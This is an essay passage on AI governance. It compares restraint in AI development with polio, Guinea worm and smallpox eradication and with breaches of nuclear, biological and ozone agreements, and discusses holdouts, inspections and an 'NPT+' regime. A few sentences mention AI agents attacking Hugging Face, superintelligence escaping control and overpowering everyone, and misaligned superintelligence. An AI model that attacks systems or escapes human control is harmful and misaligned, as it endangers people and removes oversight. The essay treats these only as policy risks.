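When the polio campaign began in 1988, the disease paralysed about a thousand children a day. *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan* (Herriman, 2026) reports 52 confirmed cases of wild polio in all of 2025, 31 in Pakistan and 21 in Afghanistan. These are the only two countries where the wild virus still circulates continuously.

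In 2026, polio cases fell in Pakistan but rose in Afghanistan. Pakistan had ten by late November, eight of them in the north-western province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa (Xinhua, *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026*, 2026). Afghanistan had 42 by 23 October, twice its total for all of 2025, and Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports that Afghan health authorities blamed the return of large numbers of refugees from Pakistan. Together, the two countries had matched the previous year's total of 52 before the year ended. Pakistan's progress did not bring eradication nearer, because the virus could still spread in Afghanistan and return.

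Some delays in eradicating polio have come from people who did not want the vaccine. In 2004, local leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano said the vaccine contained the AIDS virus and drugs that caused sterility, and refused to take part in a national vaccination day. The European Union then declined to pay for Nigeria's national programme because it thought the money would be wasted. Polio spread to nine countries that had been free of it. WHO eventually persuaded the leaders to rejoin, but by then governments had to launch special vaccination campaigns in areas with more than 300 million people. In Barrett's model, each country is a single decision-maker, but in this case one state's leaders delayed eradication worldwide without the consent of their national government.

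Polio is also harder to detect than smallpox. In 2004, officials in Sudan found it more than three years after the last reported case. They first assumed that travellers had brought it from Nigeria, but laboratory tests showed that one type of the virus had been circulating undetected for more than three years and another for nearly five. Official surveillance indicators had looked satisfactory throughout.

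Another problem is that the oral vaccine contains a live, weakened virus, which vaccinated people can pass on. This immunises some of the people around them, but the virus occasionally mutates back into a form that paralyses, and it can then cause outbreaks of vaccine-derived polio where too few people are immune. In an early WHO model, the chance of an outbreak within two years was more than 60% if every country stopped using the oral vaccine.

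Barrett cites 1998 testimony by David Satcher, then the US Surgeon General, that ending polio vaccination would save the world $1.5 billion a year, including $230 million in the United States. If countries have to keep vaccinating after eradication, they lose most of that saving, which weakens the economic case for finishing. Donors had spent more than $3 billion by 2004, yet a shortage of money had forced the campaign to cancel or postpone work in 2003.

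*Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative* reports that *Science* published some of the strongest criticism of the polio campaign in 2006. The critics doubted that eradication was possible and proposed folding the programme into ordinary immunisation once cases fell to 500 a year. Annual cases are now about a tenth of that. But Barrett considers it wasteful to hold a disease at a very low level for ever where eradication is feasible, because countries pay nearly the full cost of eradication and can never stop. Polio has been in roughly that position for two decades. Governments should continue if they can realistically finish, and settle for cheaper control if they cannot. The case for persisting therefore depends on judging whether they can finish, and that judgement has repeatedly been too optimistic. In 2004, for example, the campaign expected to stop transmission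 in about a year.

### Guinea worm: a holdout that is not a government

People catch Guinea worm by drinking contaminated water. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long comes out through a painful blister. Sufferers often cool the blister in water, where the worm releases its larvae and the cycle starts again. There is no vaccine or medicine, so campaigners teach people to avoid contaminated water and keep patients from putting their limbs in sources of drinking water.

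This has cut Guinea worm cases from an estimated 3.5 million a year in 1986 to 15 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to the Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026). The Carter Center, a charity founded by former US President Jimmy Carter, leads the campaign. Of the ten people infected in 2025, four lived in Chad, four in Ethiopia and two in South Sudan. The 2025 figures are provisional.

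The same worm infects animals. National programmes counted 683 infected animals in 2025, 445 of them in Cameroon. Cameroon had no human cases that year or the year before, so its people have little to gain from paying to clear the worm from its animals. Yet eradication cannot succeed unless it does. Cameroon is in much the same position as the tenth country in the example, although it may still decide to finish, especially with outside money.

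The cost per case is also highest in the last stage of eradication, as Fitzpatrick, Sankara and colleagues (2017) point out in *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game*. There were 25 human cases in 2016 and, after nine more years of work, there were still 10 in 2025. That year, national programmes investigated more than a million reports of possible infections, nearly all within 24 hours. That is about 100,000 reports for each human case, or about 1,400 for each infected person or animal.

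### What would bring in an AI holdout

An AI developer or state may be a weak link because it lacks the ability to be careful. A small company might want to test its models thoroughly but have no specialists to do it, just as India wanted to eliminate smallpox but lacked the organisation. The leading developers could help such a company by lending it staff, paying for evaluations or giving it safety tools, and the cost might be small compared with the benefit to everyone else.

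However, aid to AI laboratories carries a risk that smallpox aid to India did not. An expert who helps a careless laboratory understand its models may also help it build more powerful ones, whereas even a smallpox worker who did a poor job left India no more dangerous than before. The safest forms of aid are probably those that are of little use in training, such as security checks or tests of a finished model.

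Other holdouts can be careful, but it would cost them more than they would gain. Aid with the work will not change their decision, although compensation might. In the ten-country example, a payment of just over $20 million would persuade the tenth country to finish, and the other nine would gain $540 million. Compensating an AI developer is much harder. If a developer gave up profits of $20 million a year by holding back, the payments would have a present value of $400 million at a discount rate of 5%, twenty times as much as a single payment of $20 million. Frontier developers hope to earn far more than that. Payments might also encourage other companies to threaten to build dangerous systems in order to be paid to stop, whereas a country could hardly make money by reintroducing smallpox.

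Kano's leaders, by contrast, refused because they believed the vaccine was harmful. Neither free vaccine nor European money would have won them over, so WHO had to persuade them. An AI developer that considers the dangers imaginary is in a similar position. Warnings from its competitors may only make it more suspicious, since those competitors would gain if it slowed down. It might trust its own engineers, or tests it had helped to design.

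WHO could rely on persuasion because hardly anyone wanted smallpox to continue. Barrett observes that no political constituency would oppose eradication. Most of the obstacles were lack of money, poor organisation and war. A ban on advanced AI would face opposition from rich companies, their investors and governments that want the technology for their armies. The smallpox campaign nearly failed even though every country gained and almost nobody lost, so restraining AI should be much harder. Fear could offset some of this difficulty, because a developer that believes a catastrophe would kill its own staff has a stronger motive to hold back than an American taxpayer had to support eradication for a share of $150 million in savings.

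The holdouts in AI also differ from those in disease eradication. Smallpox survived longest in poor countries with wars, refugees or few roads, and wild polio survives on a troubled border. The developers able to build the most dangerous AI today are among the richest organisations in the world. They are easier to find than the last smallpox cases in the Ogaden desert were, and they have staff who could do the safety work, but outsiders have less to offer them in return for cooperating. If the cost of building dangerous systems falls far enough, weak governments will matter too, because they may be unable to police the people who build them.

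AI negotiators might copy the inspections used in the smallpox campaign. Countries could not safely stop vaccinating until they trusted one another's claims to be free of the disease, so WHO sent international commissions of scientists, deliberately including sceptics, to check. When a commission visited Indonesia in 1974, officials told its members they could go anywhere, see any record and question anyone about smallpox. Most other countries followed that example. The commissions waited at least two years after the last known case, which gave any hidden outbreak time to appear.

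Governments accepted this because they had little to hide and much to gain from being certified free of the disease. An AI company has trade secrets, and a state may regard its models as weapons, so neither will readily offer such freedom. The Guinea worm programme's cash rewards for reporting cases may be easier to copy. A reward for evidence of a forbidden training run would give employees a reason to come forward, although investigators would have to deal with many false reports, as the worm campaign does.

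### Where the comparison breaks down

Vaccination protects the vaccinated. Rich countries were free of endemic smallpox by the 1950s, when the disease was still killing very large numbers of people elsewhere. If the global campaign had failed, the United States would have kept paying about $150 million a year for protection, which would have been a nuisance rather than a disaster. But a developer that declines to build superintelligence isn't protected from one that a rival builds. The closest thing to vaccination is the kind of defence that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, such as secure software and better hospital systems. They and Yudkowsky disagree about whether it would work against a superintelligence.

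Partial success against a disease still saves many lives. Wild polio has fallen from about a thousand cases a day to about one a week, even though two countries have so far prevented eradication. Whether countries can stop vaccinating depends on the weakest link, but most of the lives saved depend on how much all countries vaccinate. If nobody could contain a superintelligence, nine developers who refrained from building one would save nobody once a tenth developer built it. If the danger is more modest and the developers' risks are independent, AI is closer to polio, since each developer that becomes more careful reduces the danger.

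Only half of Barrett's explanation for the last country's refusal applies to AI. A developer, like a country, counts only its own benefit and ignores the rest of the world's. But a country has less reason to fight a disease when its neighbours have eliminated it, whereas a developer may have more reason to be careful when its rivals are. In the earlier example of two developers that each had a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, precautions were worth 21 to a developer whose rival took none and 30 to one whose rival took them, because a developer with a careful rival has more to lose. A developer may also gain more from skipping precautions when its rivals take them, since it then has a better chance of finishing first, whereas a country gains nothing comparable by being the last one with polio.

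A campaign against a disease can fail many times and needs to succeed only once, whereas restraint in AI development has to hold every year. If a campaign has a 10% chance of succeeding in any given year, its chance of succeeding within thirty years is about 96%. Over the same period, the 2% yearly chance of a successful secret project in the earlier example adds up to about 45%. Bangladesh got a second chance after smallpox returned, and so did Nigeria's neighbours after the refusal in Kano. AI developers will get a second chance only after a failure that people can contain, as they did after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

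The smallpox campaign also gave countries a clear goal of zero cases. Fenner and colleagues think this target helped to motivate the staff, and once the campaign reached it, countries could stop vaccinating and close their smallpox wards. Even with that goal, money for the final checks ran short because the emergency seemed to be over. An AI agreement would have no last case, so governments would have to pay for inspections indefinitely. The only visible result would be the absence of a disaster, and prevention of that kind has always struggled for money.

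Eradicating smallpox has not entirely freed the world of that burden. Laboratories hold samples of dangerous viruses, and scientists had already built a virus from its published genome by the time Miller and colleagues wrote their chapter. Some countries stockpile smallpox vaccine in case terrorists use the disease. For nearly fifty years, keeping smallpox eradicated has depended on nobody releasing or recreating it.

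## What happened when states broke nuclear, biological and ozone agreements

The Soviet Union proposed the worldwide smallpox campaign and gave it large amounts of vaccine. It also produced smallpox virus for use in weapons, according to Ken Alibek, a deputy head of its secret biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992. Treaties against weapons or profitable chemicals are a closer precedent for limits on AI than smallpox eradication is, because they require governments to give up something they value and eradication did not.

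Governments or companies have broken three such agreements, on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the ozone layer. All three agreements are still in force.

### North Korea's long breakout

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970. It allows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to keep nuclear weapons. The other members promise not to acquire any and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and in return they can get help with civilian nuclear power. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so they did not break the treaty when they built weapons. North Korea cheated while it was a member, and it tested a bomb after leaving.

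North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 December 1985, but its inspection agreement did not take effect until 10 April 1992, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. It declared its nuclear material on 4 May, and the IAEA began inspections the same month. Inspectors took samples from a plant that separated plutonium from used reactor fuel. Plutonium gradually decays into americium, so chemists can estimate when a sample was last purified. The results pointed to several rounds of purification, although North Korea had declared only one. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that the findings suggested hidden plutonium.

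The IAEA then asked to take samples at two waste sites, and North Korea refused. In early 1993 the agency demanded a "special inspection", a power it had never used. North Korea responded in March by giving the three months' notice the treaty requires for withdrawal (International Peace Institute, 2010). The United States persuaded it to suspend the withdrawal one day before the notice expired, according to the United Nations.

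Under a 1994 deal, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making weapons. The freeze lasted about eight years, but during that time the US Congress refused to pay for the reactors, construction fell far behind, and North Korea acquired Pakistani nuclear technology. In 2003 it withdrew from the treaty. It tested its first bomb in October 2006, more than fourteen years after inspections began, and has tested five more since. It now has an estimated 60 warheads.

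Other governments had plenty of warning but no response strong enough to deter North Korea from building the bomb. In 1993 the UN Security Council only called on it to reconsider its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A war to destroy the programme would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the 2006 test, but sanctions have a weakest-link problem too. If nine of a country's ten trading partners stop selling it oil, the tenth can still sell it all it needs. North Korea signed a security treaty with Russia in 2024 that has helped it get around sanctions.

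So far nobody has died in a North Korean nuclear attack, and neither Japan nor South Korea has built nuclear weapons in response. Both still rely on American protection.

### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

In October 1960, John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 nations might have nuclear weapons by the end of 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). In March 1963, as president, he thought as many as 25 might have them in the 1970s (Gard, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, 2012). In January 2026, nine nations had a total of 12,187 nuclear warheads (SIPRI, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

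Kennedy's 1963 warning drew on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which Lavoy (2004) describes in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*. McNamara named eight states that might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually acquired them, though South Africa later dismantled its six bombs. The other four were Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany, which never did. McNamara had looked mainly at countries with advanced industries and missed Pakistan and North Korea, which were poor, had dangerous neighbours and later built bombs.

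Comparing nine with 25 makes the treaty look more successful than it probably was. In June 1963, five years before the treaty, American intelligence agencies predicted no "widespread proliferation" over the next ten years, according to a document in the Wilson Center archive. A 1985 intelligence assessment that Lavoy quotes found that poorer countries had never wanted the bomb as much as analysts had feared. Nuclear power had also become less attractive, and Washington and Moscow had worked together to restrict supplies. The treaty helped, but so did these factors and American promises to defend allies.

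Barrett classes non-proliferation as mutual restraint, which leaves its aggregation rule open, but it is probably best described as a weaker-link good. Suppose each nuclear state has an independent 0.5% chance of starting a nuclear war in any year. The yearly risk is then 4.4% with nine such states, 4.9% with ten and 11.8% with 25. These odds are invented, and real states are not equally dangerous, but the example shows why the treaty is still useful after North Korea's breach. A tenth state would add about half a percentage point to the yearly risk, and keeping out the next fifteen would avoid an increase of almost seven points.

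The treaty is nevertheless in poor condition. Its members review it about every five years, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the draft included a statement that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on keeping. Iran rejected the statement and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on inspected Iranian nuclear sites. The conference's president called the failure "disastrous for this regime". In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) concluded more narrowly that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes, which had also caused the deadlocks of 2015 and 2022.

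Iran may now leave the NPT. Its members of parliament were debating withdrawal in November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The head of parliament's national security committee said the necessary law would pass quickly once the country's leaders decided to leave, according to *Fars* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Парламентская газета.

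The attacks on Iran point to a risk of enforcing agreements by force. Iran was attacked when it had no bomb, while nuclear-armed North Korea has not been attacked. A government that feels threatened could reasonably conclude that it should get a weapon as quickly and secretly as possible. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, says that influential people, including some world leaders, already recommend nuclear weapons as protection against attack. Bombing a rival's data centre might likewise stop one AI project but persuade other governments to hide theirs.

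### A biological weapons programme that nobody could inspect

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but its members created no inspectorate. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager explain in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024) that governments did not think inspections could work but signed anyway because they did not regard cheating as a serious threat to their security. Biological weapons could infect the attacker's own side, and a country with nuclear weapons had little use for them. British analysts at the time thought biological weapons would have a "negligible additional deterrent effect".

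The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made civilian medicines, and employed tens of thousands of people. Alibek later recalled believing that the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, neither side could have shown the other that it was complying.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised the matter in 1980 but could not prove what had happened. The best evidence came in 1989, fourteen years after the convention came into force, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged it in 1992. Two years later the biologist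 Matthew Meselson and colleagues found that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the leak.

Other governments responded mildly. Britain and the United States complained privately, and in 1992 Russia agreed to mutual visits. The visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to visitors. A formal complaint under the convention would have gone to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. No country left the convention over the breach, and the United States did not restart its weapons programme. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement, partly because it thought inspectors would miss violations while learning American commercial and military secrets. China has a similar objection to inspections of AI laboratories.

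The world got through the Soviet breach partly by luck, because the harm depended on which germ escaped. Anthrax mainly endangers people downwind and hardly ever spreads from one person to another, so the outbreak ended near the laboratory. A leak of the smallpox virus that Alibek described could have spread to other countries, including many that had stopped vaccinating. Restraint from making contagious weapons is therefore close to a weakest-link good.

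### Trade bans and the missing CFC-11

Refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam once released large amounts of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The damage depends on how much all countries release in total, so protecting the ozone layer is a summation good. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments required rich countries to end nearly all CFC production by 1996 and developing countries to do so by 2010.

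A country that stayed out could have kept making CFCs and sold them to everyone else. The protocol therefore required members to stop trading in these chemicals, and in some products that contained them, with non-members that could not show they were following the rules. Suppose staying out saves a country 5, but it loses 1 for each member that refuses to trade with it. Staying out leaves it 3 better off if two others have joined, and 3 worse off if eight have. Once more than five have joined, the rest do better by joining too, so the trade ban can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

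The threat was credible because carrying it out cost members little and protected their own chemical companies from cheap competition. Members also set up a fund in 1990 to pay for poor countries to switch to other chemicals. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified it.

The trade ban dealt with countries that might have stayed outside. The most serious recent breach came from illegal producers inside a member country. CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, lasts about 52 years in the atmosphere on average. Scientists can therefore estimate the world's emissions from the air alone. If B is the amount of CFC-11 in the air, then

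emissions in a year = B/52 + the change in B over that year.

With 5.2 million tonnes of CFC-11 in the air, about 100,000 tonnes break down each year. If the total falls by 46,000 tonnes in a year, people must have released 54,000 tonnes, and if it falls by only 33,000, they must have released 67,000. The 5.2 million is rounded, and real estimates also have to allow for changing winds. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported a rise of this size. They found that annual emissions had grown by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, since about 2012. Leaks from old foam should have been shrinking, so somebody was probably making new CFC-11.

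The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said in July 2018 that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam. In a 2019 analysis of air measured on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, Matthew Rigby and colleagues estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the worldwide increase. Much of the world has too few monitoring stations to show where the rest came from.

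China inspected factories, closed illegal producers and promised better monitoring. The other members did not punish it. Worldwide emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000, close to the earlier level. Sunyoung Park and colleagues found a matching fall in eastern China and thought the world had probably avoided any substantial delay in the recovery of the ozone layer.

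The breach went unreported for about five years, but the extra 13,000 tonnes a year were only about 4% of CFC-11 emissions at their peak in the late 1980s. Under a summation rule, where damage depends on total emissions, several years of cheating did limited harm, and stopping it prevented most of the rest. It also helped that the companies responsible were breaking Chinese law, so the government had little reason to defend them. A state that had ordered the production itself would have been harder to persuade to stop.

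### What surviving a breach can show

The nuclear, biological and ozone cases do not show whether an AI agreement could survive a few breaches. People who want a ban on superintelligence claim that the first breach could leave no chance to recover. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that people could not stop the first secretly built superintelligence. North Korea's tests and China's CFC-11 would have turned out the same way whether or not people could stop it, so they are no reason to change that estimate. Better evidence would come from AI itself, such as whether people can contain systems that try to escape control.

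Counting survivals has a further problem. If a past breach had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it, so historians can only find breaches that people survived.

The record is more useful for practical questions, and above all for how quickly cheating comes to light. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a ban on a powerful technology has to leave enough time to find and stop a violator. In other words,

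time to detect + time to stop < time the violator needs.

If a secret AI project takes two years and other states need six months to stop it, they have to find it within eighteen months. Scientists took about five years to discover the new CFC-11 emissions. At that speed, they would find the AI project three years after it had finished. The Soviet biological weapons programme went far longer without being exposed in detail. Inspectors in North Korea were much faster once they got in, but by then the country had been in the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than six years.

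North Korea also shows that having enough time does not guarantee success, since other states had fourteen years to stop it and failed. Members of an AI agreement would need to decide in advance how to respond to a violation, and be willing to carry out that response against a country they feared.

CFC-11 was unusually easy to detect because it spreads through the whole atmosphere, so scientists could measure it without China's permission. A secret training run leaves no trace that scientists can sample from anywhere in the world. Chips and electricity use can reveal large projects, but smaller ones would resemble the Soviet laboratories, which outsiders came to understand mainly because an insider talked. That is a good argument for protecting AI employees who report violations and offering them somewhere safe to go.

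Inducements have a mixed record. The ozone fund worked well because the change it paid for was fairly inexpensive for poor countries and the money arrived. North Korea wanted much more, and the United States did not fully deliver what it promised. Even so, North Korea's main reactor produced no new plutonium for eight years, a considerable gain in return for some fuel oil and a construction project that was never finished. A delay of eight years might be very valuable in AI if somebody used it to make the technology safer.

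### A non-proliferation treaty for AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a non-proliferation regime may be the necessary foundation for governing AI. In their version, "NPT+", a few leading powers would keep the most advanced AI, prevent its spread to others, agree among themselves on how to use it, and compensate everyone else. For instance, other countries could use powerful models over the internet without receiving the models themselves, much as NPT members can get help with nuclear power without getting a bomb.

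Their main reason is that great powers have accepted this kind of arrangement before. It preserves those powers' lead. It also requires less intrusive inspection, because tracking goods that cross borders is easier than monitoring activity inside another country's laboratories. Some controls do not need the excluded countries' consent. The United States was able to restrict exports of advanced chips on its own because chipmakers abroad depended on American design software.

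Cheating should also be less tempting. The tenth country to acquire nuclear weapons changes the balance of power much less than the first did, so the existing powers can tolerate an occasional failure. This argument is weaker for AI if the tenth developer's system could escape and overpower everyone, regardless of how many other countries already have such systems.

Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge several practical weaknesses in the proposal. Companies want to sell to excluded countries, and governments want to help friendly ones. Support for controls also tends to fade when the danger seems smaller, as it did after the Cold War, when Western countries replaced strict controls on technology exports with looser ones. AI is harder to control than uranium because billions of people may use it on ordinary devices, and anyone can copy software. The excluded countries would resent depending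 on the others, as many non-nuclear states do now. Partial controls might even make some of them more dangerous, because a country short of computing power may skip safety work to keep up.

A more basic objection is that NPT+ would let the leading powers continue. The NPT has not stopped its five recognised nuclear states from keeping thousands of warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to reduce theirs because, once each could survive an attack and strike back, more warheads added little. Emery-Xu and colleagues think NPT+ could be enough if AI is similar, and developers who have a safe system see little advantage in a slightly better but riskier one. If each advance still greatly rewards risk-taking, limiting the number of developers only postpones a disaster. And if present methods would produce a misaligned superintelligence in anyone's hands, as MIRI believes,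 it would be unsafe to let even one developer continue.

The alternative is to limit the leading powers too, and to verify that they comply. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear example of major powers accepting such limits on a powerful military technology that had no substitute. Major powers gave up biological weapons when they had nuclear ones, and kept nuclear weapons out of orbit when they saw little use for them there. The United States agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences that did not work well, and left the treaty thirty years later when better ones seemed possible. Another option would be to give a single international organisation exclusive control of advanced AI, as American officials proposed for atomic energy in 1946. States would have to trust it with enormous power. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to say which approach is most feasible.

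The lack of a precedent is a serious problem for a ban on superintelligence, but it may not rule one out. Governments gave up biological weapons partly because the weapons could harm the side that used them. A superintelligence that its makers could not control would have the same defect in an extreme form, so a government convinced of the danger would have little reason to want one. It would also have to convince the people running its own secret programmes. The Soviet Union's generals built biological weapons even though they had heard that such weapons were of little military use.
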